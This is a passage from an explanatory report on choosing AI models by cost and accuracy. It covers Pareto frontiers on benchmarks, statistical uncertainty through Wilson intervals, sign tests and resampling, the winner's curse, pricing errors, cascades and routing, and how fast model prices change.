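Expensive models can also fall off the frontier on hard tests. The first version of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (July 2026) gave agents 46 long tasks in a command-line terminal. Grok 4.5 solved the most tasks, 28.3%, at about $11 per task. GPT-5.4 was the most expensive model at about $26 per task, but it solved far fewer tasks than Grok 4.5 or its successors, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $21.

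### Dominated on easy work, needed for hard work

A model that is dominated on one test may be the only one that can do harder work. In their medical study, for example, Nananukul and Kejriwal also asked 2,576 of the questions without showing the answer choices. GPT-5.6 Luna was 1.2 points more accurate than DeepSeek V4 Flash on these questions with the choices, and 7.0 points more accurate without them (65.9% against 58.9%).

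The frontier also changed. On the full multiple-choice test, Qwen 3.7 Plus dominated Luna. Without the choices, Luna dominated Qwen, with accuracy 5.2 points higher and a run cost of $3.80 against $5.26. Part of this reversal comes from leaving out the fourth benchmark, PubMedQA, on which Qwen had done better. But the wider gap between Luna and V4 Flash was measured on the same questions in both formats, so it is good evidence that the answer choices had hidden a difference between the models.

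On very hard tasks, the most expensive models may have no cheap rival. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 tasks. Four were on the frontier:

| Model | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan hy4 | 19.5% | $3.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.1% | $32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.6% | $68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.1% | $397 |

Hunyuan hy4 was the cheapest model and solved at least as many tasks as each of the 11 models missing from the table, so those 11 are off the frontier. (Several of the researchers work for Tencent, which makes hy4.) But hy4 solved fewer than half as many tasks as either Sol or Astra, the two most expensive models. The costs leave out discounts for cached text, so the real bills would be lower, but the expensive models are on the frontier even without those discounts.

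Astra's lead came from 30 tasks that required reproducing a program's behaviour from examples. Astra solved 24 of these, Sol solved 18, and no other model solved more than nine. On the other 47 tasks, Sol solved 14 and Astra 13, so a user whose work is all like those tasks would have little reason to pay for Astra.

A stricter definition of success can also put an expensive model back on the frontier. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 trials of each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra was off the frontier when each successful trial counted, but on it when a task counted only if all 20 trials succeeded. If trials are independent, a model with a 99% chance of success in each trial has an 82% chance of succeeding in all 20 (0.99²⁰), while a model with a 95% chance in each has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰), so a four-point gap in single trials becomes a 46-point gap.

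### Testing at the difficulty of the real work

To find out whether an expensive model is worth having, a user needs test problems about as hard as the ones the model will meet in use. The gap in accuracy between two models depends on the mix:

overall gap = (share of easy problems × gap on easy) + (share of hard problems × gap on hard)

Suppose two models both solve 99% of easy problems, but the cheap one solves 20% of hard problems and the expensive one 60%. On a test with only easy problems, they are equally accurate, so the expensive model falls off the frontier. If 10% of the real work is hard, the expensive model leads by 4 percentage points, and if 40% is hard, it leads by 16.

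The user can sample problems from real work, sort them by difficulty and draw a separate chart for each level. Across all ExtractBench documents, Claude Code was off the frontier, with an F1 of 87.1 at 16.2 cents per page. On the 20 documents longer than 50 pages, it was on the frontier, with an F1 of 88.1 at 3.4 cents. GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.5 Flash cost far less, but both scored below 40 on these documents, mostly because they left out records. Twenty documents are too few for a precise ranking, but these gaps are large.

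The measure of difficulty should be independent of the models being compared, such as document length, the number of steps or the time a person needs. Keeping only the problems that the cheap model failed would favour the expensive one, which is the same bias as in the sketching study's 19 hard problems.

The sample must also include the hardest cases that matter. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 models at identifying what a user's message is asking for. On SNIPS, an easy set, 32 models exceeded 80% accuracy, including BLOOM-7B, which scored 91.4% but did very poorly on other sets. On the hardest set, no model exceeded 53.7%. Someone whose messages resemble SNIPS can reasonably choose the cheapest model that does well on it, since paying more would gain very little.

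## How sure can one be that a point lies on the frontier?

A frontier is less certain than it looks, because its points are measured accuracies and costs that would differ on another set of problems or in a second run. Large gaps usually remain, but small ones may not, and many published frontiers contain steps of a few percentage points measured on 100 problems or fewer.

### How far off can a score be?

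The problems in a benchmark are a sample of the problems a user might have, and another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this sampling error could be. If researchers repeated the test on many samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. For a share s of n problems solved, the Wilson interval is:

[s + z²/(2n) ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

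In the Gemini sketching study, Flash solved 17 of the 19 hard problems in a single attempt, and Lite solved 15 with 10 × 10 sketching. The formula gives intervals of 68.6% to 97.1% for Flash and 56.7% to 91.5% for Lite, matching those Jiang and colleagues report. The intervals overlap from 68.6% to 91.5%, so the two configurations could be equally accurate.

Many evaluations use a simpler interval, s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and therefore on large samples. For Flash, it runs from 75.7% to an impossible 103.3%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested both kinds of interval on simulated results. With 100 questions, the simpler 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Wilson intervals contained it close to 95% of the time even on small tests.

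### Comparing two models on the same problems

Checking whether two intervals overlap is a crude test. Suppose two scores come from separate samples and have the same standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error. Their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores reaches 3.9 standard errors, but a gap of 2.8 is already statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When both models answer the same problems, a better test uses only the problems that one model solves and the other fails, because the rest do not help to show which is better.

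In both of these invented cases, model A solves 85 problems out of 100 and model B solves 77:

| Result | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75 | 67 |
| Only A right | 10 | 18 |
| Only B right | 2 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 13 | 5 |

The Wilson intervals, 76.7% to 90.7% for A and 67.8% to 84.2% for B, overlap in both cases. The exact sign test treats each disagreement as a coin flip, because equally good models would win about half of them each. In case 1, A wins 10 of 12 disagreements. The chance that 12 fair coin flips split at least this unevenly, in either direction, is:

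2 × (66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.039

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 10, 11 and 12 heads. Since 0.039 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, A is probably better. In case 2, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 has a chance of 0.18, so the same two scores are much weaker evidence that A is better. Readers need the split as well as the accuracies to tell the two cases apart.

The test shows that the 19 hard problems are only weak evidence that Flash is more accurate than Lite with sketching. No configuration solved the two problems that Flash missed, so Flash solved everything that Lite solved with sketching, plus two more problems. If the two were equally accurate, two such differences would still favor the same one half the time. The case for Flash therefore rests on its price. It costs so much less than 10 × 10 sketching that it dominates even if the two are equally accurate.

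The full benchmark gives better evidence on accuracy. Flash solved 158 of its 164 problems, and sketching solved 151. This difference is statistically significant under a sign test if sketching solved at most one problem that Flash missed.

For scores that are not simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error (SE) of the difference between two models:

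SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the models' scores on individual problems. If the two models' standard errors are equal and r is 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference by 29%. Averaging several runs reduces it further. For a model that solves about half of HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that a gap must be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 points in a paired comparison, and 2 to 4 points in a paired comparison with averaged runs.

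### A reanalysis of the agent leaderboards

Srinivasan reported in November 2026 that paired tests left 27 of 35 frontier steps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard statistically unresolved. A step runs from one configuration on the frontier to the next more expensive one. It is unresolved if the test can't rule out that the two are equally accurate.

The analysis used 262 runs on seven benchmarks, with costs recalculated from token logs at a common set of prices. Srinivasan compared every pair of runs on the same benchmark with the exact sign test (here also called McNemar's test). At the 5% level, chance alone could produce up to about 270 apparent differences between equally good runs across the 5,371 comparisons. Srinivasan therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of the differences it accepts.

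Small benchmarks can detect only large gaps. If two models are equally accurate, the chance that five disagreements all favour the same model is 0.063, and the chance that six do is 0.031, so a significant result at the 0.05 level needs at least six disagreements. The smallest gap the test can detect on n tasks is therefore 6/n, even before the correction. Since models usually disagree in both directions, the true gap generally has to be larger. The last column shows the gap needed for an 80% chance of detection, according to Srinivasan's simulations.

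| Benchmark | Tasks | Unresolved steps | Smallest resolvable gap | Gap with 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 307 | 0 of 4 | 2.0 points | 6.6 points |
| GAIA | 165 | 7 of 9 | 3.6 points | 13.3 points |
| SciCode | 65 | 2 of 2 | 9.2 points | 12.2 points |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 6 of 6 | 12.0 points | 30.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 3 of 4 | 12.5 points | 20.7 points |
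| CORE-Bench | 45 | 7 of 8 | 13.3 points | 24.9 points |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 of 2 | 18.2 points | 22.8 points |

On AssistantBench, only 15.2 points separate the best run from the worst, so the test could not have distinguished any pair.

On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the most accurate run cost $170.78 for the 48 tasks. A run costing $34.16 solved seven fewer, a gap of 14.6 points, but the test found no significant difference between them. The difference would have been significant if the more expensive run had solved every task the cheaper one did, so the cheaper run must have solved at least one task that the more expensive run missed.

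Srinivasan warns that an unresolved difference between two runs does not mean they are equally accurate. The data ruled out a difference of more than 10 points for only 4.8% of the SWE-bench pairs. If the 14.6-point gap is real, a team that picks the cheaper run will fix 146 fewer bugs in every thousand, at a fifth of the cost. The unresolved result is a good reason to test both runs on more tasks, but not to assume that the cheaper one is as good.

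The count of 27 also makes the frontiers look less informative than they are. Neighbouring runs often have similar accuracies, so every difference between neighbours can be too small to detect statistically even when the cheapest and most accurate runs are far apart in accuracy. On SWE-bench, only four cheaper runs could not be statistically distinguished from the most accurate one.

Larger benchmarks reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed nine models' results on MMLU, a large set of knowledge questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correcting for comparisons among all 36 pairs.

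### Why the frontier keeps lucky points

A configuration gets onto the frontier by scoring higher than everything cheaper, which is easier with a lucky score. Suppose ten models have different prices but are all equally accurate. The true frontier contains only the cheapest. In a test, each model's score includes some luck, and going up in price, the k-th model has a 1/k chance of having the best score so far. Ignoring ties, the expected number of models on the measured frontier is:

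1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9

The chart will therefore show about two steps, on average, where paying more appears to buy accuracy but doesn't.

Statisticians call the resulting overestimate of the top score the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured it by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the top-ranked model's two scores differed by an average of 2.38 points. They then estimated the inflation by repeatedly resampling the tasks and ranking the models again. Subtracting this estimate reduced the average difference to 0.73 points.

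On the full SWE-bench Verified benchmark, with 500 tasks and 173 entries, the same correction lowers the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. This 0.9-point drop is small, but it is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

### Test sets made of one model's failures

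A test made of the problems that one model failed is biased against that model. Suppose models A and B each solve 80 out of 100 problems and have no failures in common. On A's 20 failures, A scores 0% and B scores 100%. On B's 20 failures, the scores are reversed.

Luck adds to this bias. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems and fails 20 in one run, those failures are bad luck, and it will solve about 16 of them in the next run. In the Gemini study, a second run of Lite solved 3 of the 19 problems recorded as failures, so a few of those failures were probably bad luck, though most were persistent.

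Agents can vary even more between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, but they estimate that in five attempts per task it would solve 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time. A single run would therefore count many tasks as failures even though the agent can sometimes solve them. The variation persisted at temperature zero because small differences early in a run led to different solutions.

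The bias also occurs outside sampling studies. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined two language benchmarks whose creators had collected questions that a particular model got wrong. The questions were harder for every model tested, but they appeared to be disproportionately hard for the model used to collect them.

In single attempts, Flash led Lite by 74 points on the 19 hard problems, compared with 11 points on the whole benchmark. The lead is larger on the hard problems partly because that set leaves out problems that both models solve. A buyer with ordinary programming problems should expect a lead closer to 11 points.

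### Uncertainty in cost

A point can also be too far left or right on the chart. Moon called Claude Sonnet 5 five times on each of 30 competition problems. On one problem, with the same settings, the cost ranged from $0.0006 to $0.39, a factor of about 600. Averaging over 30 problems still leaves wide intervals:

| Model, default effort | Accuracy | 95% interval | Mean cost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
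| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.3% | 77.9% to 99.2% | $0.023 | $0.017 to $0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.3% | 81.3% to 98.7% | $0.070 | $0.044 to $0.101 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 88.4% to 100% | $0.216 | $0.112 to $0.367 |

Terra's point dominates Sonnet's. Their cost intervals are far apart, so Terra was almost certainly cheaper on problems like these. But Terra's accuracy lead is only two points, and if Sonnet is actually more accurate, it could belong on the frontier. Fable's mean cost would fall from $0.216 to $0.155 without its most expensive problem.

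Pairing can also reveal cost differences that are not clear from separate intervals. When Moon explicitly requested high effort, which is also Sonnet's default, the mean cost was $0.080, with an interval of $0.051 to $0.116 that overlaps almost completely with the default's. Comparing the two problem by problem gave a difference of 1.0 cent, with an interval of 0.2 to 2.0 cents, though the order of the calls may have caused this difference.

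Confidence intervals don't account for mistakes in the measurement. One run had a published cost of $489.29, but Srinivasan recalculated it as $41.76. The original program had probably counted cached tokens twice. In SELF-POT, a missing library lowered Opus's programming score by six points.

### Resampling the frontier

To see how errors in accuracy and cost affect the frontier together, researchers can resample the problems:

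1. Draw n problems at random from the n in the test, allowing repeats, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recalculate the accuracy and mean cost of every configuration on this same draw.
3. Find the frontier.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and record how often each configuration is on the frontier.

*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) did this 10,000 times for methods that shorten a model's reasoning, using reasoning length instead of dollars. On HarmBench, a safety test, the frontier had exactly its original members in only 30.8% of the draws. But two of those members were on it in 91.2% and 99.8% of the draws, and most of the changes came from other methods joining. So some points can be quite secure even when the frontier as a whole is uncertain. On FaithEval, another benchmark, the full original set returned in 95.3% of the draws.

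A point's place on the frontier can also be less certain than it looks. In *STARE* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about long videos, one method was on the frontier in 11 of 18 test settings, or 61.1%. In the resamples, that share averaged 49.8%, with a 95% interval of 33.3% to 66.7%.

These frequencies indicate how stable a point's place on the frontier is, not the probability that it truly belongs there, because resampling can only reuse results from the test. On the 19 hard problems, Flash solved two that Lite with 10 × 10 sketching missed, and sketching solved none that Flash missed. About 12% of draws would leave out both of those two problems and produce a tie, and Flash would lead in the rest. Sketching would therefore be dominated in every draw, but the true share of similar problems that sketching solves and Flash misses could still be as high as 15%. Similarly, Fable's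 perfect score would stay at 100% in every draw, even though its true success rate could be lower.

Resampling also can't account for configurations that nobody tested. If the measurements are right and prices don't change, a dominated configuration stays dominated however many others are added, but a new configuration can push others off the frontier. Jiang and colleagues tested one model family at one effort level, so their results show Flash on the frontier only among those options.

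The prompt is another setting that testers rarely vary. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), small changes to the prompt moved three models' scores about 11 to 58 times as much as rerunning the same prompt at temperature zero. Reruns mattered far less in that study than in the experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues, perhaps because long coding tasks like theirs give small differences more time to grow. Testers should therefore measure the variation from both prompt changes and reruns on the task at hand.

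### What to report with a frontier

Someone who publishes a frontier, or draws one to choose a model, can make its uncertainty visible by reporting the following:

- **Resampled membership.** Give the share of resamples in which each configuration is on the frontier. Repeated answers to one problem must stay together in the resampling, because five calls on each of 30 problems still amount to only 30 independent problems. The same applies to related questions. Miller found that allowing for questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test.
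- **Paired tests.** Test each step along the frontier on the same problems, correct for the number of comparisons, and publish the wins and losses in both directions. In *ROM* (2026), which reports both paired tests and resampled membership, a method for stopping unnecessary reasoning was more accurate than the unmodified model in 22 of 25 settings, but significantly so in only 14.
- **Repeated runs.** Run each configuration several times and average the results. If problems range evenly from impossible to certain, Miller calculates that two runs reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four runs by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, so after a few it is better to add new problems.
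- **Held-out problems.** Choose the frontier on one set of problems and report its accuracy and cost on another, so that luck in the first set doesn't inflate the final scores.
- **Representative costs.** Measure cost on a random sample of the work. Srinivasan found that testing only tasks of medium difficulty, which are useful for telling models apart, underestimated the cost of SWE-bench by 20%, because the hardest tasks cost the most per attempt.

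## How should someone deploying a model choose?

A frontier usually contains several configurations, and someone deploying a model has to choose one. The more accurate configurations on the frontier cost more, so the right choice depends on how much an extra correct answer is worth, which the chart doesn't show. To make this choice, researchers have proposed either dividing cost by accuracy or putting a dollar price on each mistake.

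### Cost per correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, calculate what a user should expect to pay for one correct answer to a problem:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / chance that one attempt is correct

If an attempt costs $0.02 and succeeds half the time, a correct answer takes two attempts on average and costs $0.04. If the model never succeeds, the expected cost of a correct answer is infinite. Erol and colleagues therefore include a human expert, priced at an estimated market wage, as an alternative and take the cheaper of the two for each problem.

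Researchers tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks. Every kind of model could add two-digit numbers, so the cheapest model was the best choice for that task. OpenAI's o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct sum as Llama-3.1-8B. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, the reasoning model o3-mini with an expert as backup cost $2.03 per problem. GPT-4o with the same backup cost $14.01, because the expert had to solve far more of the problems.

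Erol and colleagues also found that majority voting over three or four answers saved nothing on any benchmark, and they conclude that such methods rarely justify their cost. But their formula guarantees this result. A vote over k samples costs k times as much as one sample. The vote can be right only if at least one sample is right, and the chance of that is at most k times the chance for a single sample. So the cost per correct answer can't fall, even if accuracy improves.

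In the experiment by Gravara and colleagues, for example, a vote over four answers raised a small Llama model's accuracy on school arithmetic from 72% to 80%. The vote added $0.08 per 1,000 questions and more than tripled the cost per correct answer. But it also prevented 80 errors per 1,000 questions, so it was worth paying for if each error cost more than a tenth of a cent.

Choosing by cost per correct answer also favours cheap, inaccurate models. The table gives this cost for three single attempts from the mathematics part of SELF-POT, the benchmark that compares low-cost models with Claude Opus 5.5.

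| Single attempt | Solved out of 60 | Cost per problem | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32 | $0.026 | $0.049 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46 | $0.051 | $0.067 |
| Opus 5.5 | 57 | $0.103 | $0.108 |

GPT-OSS has the lowest ratio in this table, 4.9 cents, although it fails on almost half the problems. The ratio counts the money spent on wrong answers but not any harm they do. Picking the model with the lowest ratio gives the same choice as assuming that each error costs 4.9 cents, a figure few users would choose on purpose.

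The table is also flawed because it divides average cost by average accuracy. Zellinger and Thomson object that repeated attempts at one problem don't succeed at the model's average rate. The invented model described earlier fails every time on half its problems, but its average accuracy of 15% wrongly suggests that every problem takes about seven attempts. Erol and colleagues avoid this error by measuring the success rate on each problem separately, though they still assume that the user can recognise a correct answer at no cost and stop there.

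### A price for each mistake

Zellinger and Thomson instead convert everything the user cares about into dollars:

total cost = model cost + (price of an error × chance of an error) + (price of a minute × minutes of waiting)

The price of an error is the smallest payment that would make up for one wrong answer. The best configuration is the one with the lowest total. If waiting time doesn't matter, an expensive configuration beats a cheap one when an error costs more than:

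break-even price = difference in cost / difference in accuracy

For many tasks, a user can estimate the price of an error from the time it takes to put a mistake right. If a mistake costs an employee on $30 an hour ten minutes, the price is $5. Mistakes that nobody notices are harder to price. For a wrong medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson start with the average cost of a malpractice suit, which they round to $500,000. They assume one suit per 100,000 diagnoses, two thirds of suits arising from a real error, and an error in one diagnosis out of 100:

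$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) ≈ $333

This covers only what the doctor or insurer pays. It leaves out harm to patients who never sue, so a hospital that counts that harm should use a higher price.

Zellinger and Thomson applied the method to 500 of the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark, using three reasoning models and three without extended reasoning. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long, but they made far fewer errors. If waiting costs nothing, they are the better choice once an error costs more than $0.01, according to the paper's abstract, or $0.20, according to the figure given with the results. Even $0.20 is small, since five minutes of work at $12 an hour costs $1. Waiting time has a larger effect, raising the break-even point to about $10 per error if each minute of waiting costs $5.

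They conclude that anyone automating meaningful human work should typically use the most powerful model available. That is sound advice for tasks like theirs, where the models differ widely in accuracy. When two models are equally accurate, the cheaper one is always better, however much an error costs.

The more an error costs, the harder it is to establish that two models are equally accurate. In the actuarial test described earlier, four models each scored 98% on 100 questions, and the most expensive cost about 1.4 cents more per question than the cheapest. At $100 per error, an accuracy gain of 0.02 percentage points would repay the difference, but 100 questions are too few to detect a gain that small.

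### A worked choice from SELF-POT

The next table takes the cost of each single attempt in the mathematics results, at DeepSeek's peak rate, and adds the price of errors. The option with the lowest total in each row is the best choice.

| Price of an error | GPT-OSS-120B | Flash | Opus 5.5 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $0.049 | $0.063 | $0.106 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| $0.20 | $0.119 | $0.098 | $0.113 | Flash |
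| $1 | $0.49 | $0.28 | $0.15 | Opus 5.5 |
| $10 | $4.69 | $2.38 | $0.60 | Opus 5.5 |

The choice between Flash and Opus changes at:

($0.103 − $0.051) / (95.0% − 76.7%) ≈ $0.28

Opus is therefore best if a wrong answer costs more than about 28 cents, Flash is best between 11 and 28 cents, and GPT-OSS is best below that. The test had only 60 problems, so the true accuracy gap between Flash and Opus could easily be 10 points or 25, which would move the break-even point between them to 52 or 21 cents. Opus is the better choice in either case for someone who loses $5 per mistake, but someone who loses 30 cents needs a larger test to choose between the two.

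Waiting time could also decide which model to choose. Flash generated about eight times as many tokens per problem as Opus. If that made it one minute slower, a user who values time at $30 an hour would lose 50 cents' worth of time, almost ten times what Flash saves on the bill.

At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, Flash with a judge is on the frontier in the results of Yang and colleagues, at $0.088 per problem and 86.7% accuracy. Yet there is no price of an error at which it is the best choice:

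- It beats a single attempt by Flash, now about $0.026, only if an error costs more than about $0.62.
- It beats Opus only if an error costs less than $0.18.

No price meets both conditions. The random mix of Flash and Opus mentioned earlier, which sends about 81% of the problems to Opus, solves about 91% for the same $0.088. The vote over three answers fails the same test, because it would be worth choosing only if an error cost both more than $0.70 and less than $0.27. At the off-peak rate, the choice is therefore between one attempt by Flash and one by Opus, which break even when an error costs $0.42.

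### Trying the small model first

Escalation works between models as well as between effort levels. In a cascade, every problem goes to the small model first, and only those with doubtful answers go on to the large one. With d as the share of problems passed on, a cascade costs:

cost of a cascade = cost of small model + cost of the check + d × cost of large model

If checking Flash's answers is free, a cascade from Flash to Opus costs less than Opus alone only if it sends fewer than half the problems to Opus at the peak rate, or fewer than three quarters at the off-peak rate. Problems sent to Opus also take longer, because they wait for both models.

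Accuracy depends on whether the check catches the small model's mistakes. The next table shows three hypothetical checks on Flash's answers, at the peak rate. It assumes that each check is free and that Opus correctly solves 95% of the problems it receives. That percentage is probably too high, because problems that Flash gets wrong tend to be hard for Opus too.

| Check | Passed to Opus | Cost | Accuracy | Random mix at the same cost |
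|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error, with no false alarms | 23% | $0.075 | 99% | 85% |
| Finds 70% of errors, flags 20% of right answers | 32% | $0.084 | 91% | 88% |
| Flags answers at random | 23% | $0.075 | 81% | 85% |

With a perfect check, the cascade would be cheaper and more accurate than Opus alone. If the check is useless, the cascade is worse than splitting the problems at random between the two models, because the user pays for Flash's discarded answers. With the moderately good check, the cascade is the best option if an error costs between about $0.22 and $0.54. Above about $0.54, the mistakes the check misses cost more than the cascade saves.

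Zellinger and Thomson give a general formula for a cascade's error rate:

error of cascade = (1 − d) × error of small + d × error of large + Cov(D, large wrong) − Cov(D, small wrong)

D is 1 if a problem goes to the large model and 0 otherwise. The first two terms give the error rate from passing on problems at random. Cov is the covariance, which here equals d times the amount by which a model's error rate on the passed-on problems exceeds its overall error rate. For the moderately good check, Flash is wrong on 52% of the passed-on problems and 23% of all problems, so the last term is 0.32 × 0.28, or about 9 points. This term lowers the cascade's error rate from 17.5% to 8.6%.

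Zellinger and Thomson tested cascades that put one of three small models in front of a large one, Qwen3 235B. The small model checked its own answer by estimating the chance that it was right, a method called self-verification. If waiting cost nothing, Qwen3 alone was generally better than a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. But Qwen3 was slow, and when waiting cost $0.50 per minute, the break-even cost of an error rose to $10.

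The cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B did much better than the others, beating Qwen3 alone at prices of up to $10,000 per error. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate by itself than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but it was better at detecting its own mistakes, which matters more in a cascade. It also graded all the answers and may have repeated some of its own misjudgments, which weakens the comparison, but Zellinger and Thomson expect the effect to be small because the grader could see the correct answers. Anyone building a cascade should test how well each candidate's check separates right answers from wrong ones, rather than simply putting the most accurate small model first.

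A router chooses the model before either one answers, so the user pays for only one. The router has less information to use, because it has the question but no attempted answer. Routing by type of task is easier than predicting the difficulty of each question. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that different models led on different tasks in 2026, and that simple routing was enough to get the best model for each. In the study of Gemini tiers described earlier, a rule that sent retrieval to Pro and text matching to Flash-Lite would also have selected the best model for each task.

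A router can also pass a problem to a person, which Zellinger and Thomson treat as an abstention with its own price. If a person's review costs $2 and an error costs $50, the router should hand over any problem the model has more than a 4% chance of getting wrong.

### When to keep the small model and spend more on it

Extra computation on a small model is still the right choice in some situations:

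- **The user can't have the larger model.** A privacy rule may keep data on the user's own machines, a contract may name one provider, or the larger model may not fit the hardware or answer in time. The user should take the barred models off the chart and apply the price of an error to the rest. For someone restricted to Flash, three answers and a judge are worth buying if an error costs more than $1.25 at the peak rate, or $0.62 off-peak.
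- **There is no higher tier.** A user who already has the best model can only add computation to it or bring in a person.
- **A cheap test reliably recognises correct answers.** The same test makes a good check for a cascade, so the user should also try one in which the large model takes over after a few failures.
- **The price gap is very wide.** By the break-even rule, this leaves room for many samples, provided that the small model sometimes solves the problems in question.

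A user should check that the restriction applies before accepting it. For instance, a company that rules out a provider for privacy reasons may be able to get a larger open-weight model from a host it already trusts.

### How quickly does a chart go out of date?

The price gap between models can widen or close within weeks. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, dates the price changes from June to September 2026. The table lists input and output prices per million tokens for OpenAI's smallest and largest GPT-5.6 tiers and the GPT-6 models that followed them.

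| Date | Luna | Sol | Luna attempts for the price of one by Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | $1 and $6 | $5 and $30 | 5 |
| July 30 | $0.20 and $1.20 | $5 and $30 | 25 |
| August 21 | $0.20 and $1.20 | $4 and $20 | 17 to 20 |
| September 22 (GPT-6) | $0.10 and $0.50 | $2 and $10 | 20 |

The last column assumes equal token counts. At the end of July, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced price cuts of 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, which made Terra more expensive relative to Luna. Anyone who had calculated in June that five attempts by Luna couldn't match one by Sol would then have had to repeat the calculation with 25 attempts, because the same money bought five times as many.

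The price of cached text can change while the main prices stay the same. On September 1, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 at Fable 5's input and output prices but cut the price of reading cached text from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. Woolf puts cache reads at 96% to 99% of a coding agent's token expenditure and infers that the model became 70% to 75% cheaper to use. That is right if the percentages are shares of dollars, but the saving is smaller if they are shares of tokens. For example, if an agent's tokens are 97% cached input, 2% fresh input and 1% output, cache reads made up 58% of its bill at the old price, and the cut lowers the bill by 44%.

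New models change a chart of accuracy against cost more than price cuts do. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3 at $10 and $50. GPT-6.1 Sol followed on September 29 at $2 and $10, and Woolf judged it comparable to Astra. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* also finds that the budget tier of 2026 matched the previous quarter's flagship on most professional and agentic benchmarks.

The prices of existing models change less. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) tracked 374 paid models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to many providers' models. During the month, 83% of them kept the same price. The others changed price 252 times, and almost half of those changes were increases. Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) reports a broader rise in prices early in 2026.

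Estimates of the long-run decline vary with what researchers hold fixed:

- Epoch AI measured how fast the price per token fell for models that reached a given score. The rate ranged from 9 to 900 times per year, depending on the score, and was 40 times per year for GPT-4's score on graduate-level science questions.
- Gundlach and colleagues, whose overall estimate of 5 to 10 times per year counts the tokens each model used, found a similar spread. On the same kind of science questions, the price of the highest range of scores fell 31-fold per year, and that of the lowest only 1.7-fold.
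- Erol and colleagues found that the cost per correct answer, with a human expert as backup, halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024. These rates amount to about 25-fold and 3-fold per year.
- Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, looked at list prices without holding quality fixed. They halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, with no steady decline for flagships.

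Du's result for flagships depends partly on how they are defined. A model counts as a flagship only if its input price is above $5 per million tokens, so it leaves the group if its price falls below that. Estimates that account for the number of tokens used are the most useful to a buyer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Reaching about 27% accuracy took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold, or fivefold at a yearly rate.

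As models get cheaper, it makes sense to choose the more accurate one more often, because the cost of an error stays the same. If every model became ten times cheaper, the cost per error at which Flash and Opus break even would drop from 28 cents to 2.8 cents.

### When to measure again

A user can work out in advance which changes in price or accuracy would alter their choice. At $1 per error, Flash's mistakes alone cost 23 cents per problem, more than the total for Opus, so Opus would be the better choice even if Flash were free. That user can ignore DeepSeek's price cuts and watch for more accurate models instead. At $0.20 per error, Flash's total is only 1.5 cents lower, and a 15% price cut for Opus would make Opus the cheaper choice.

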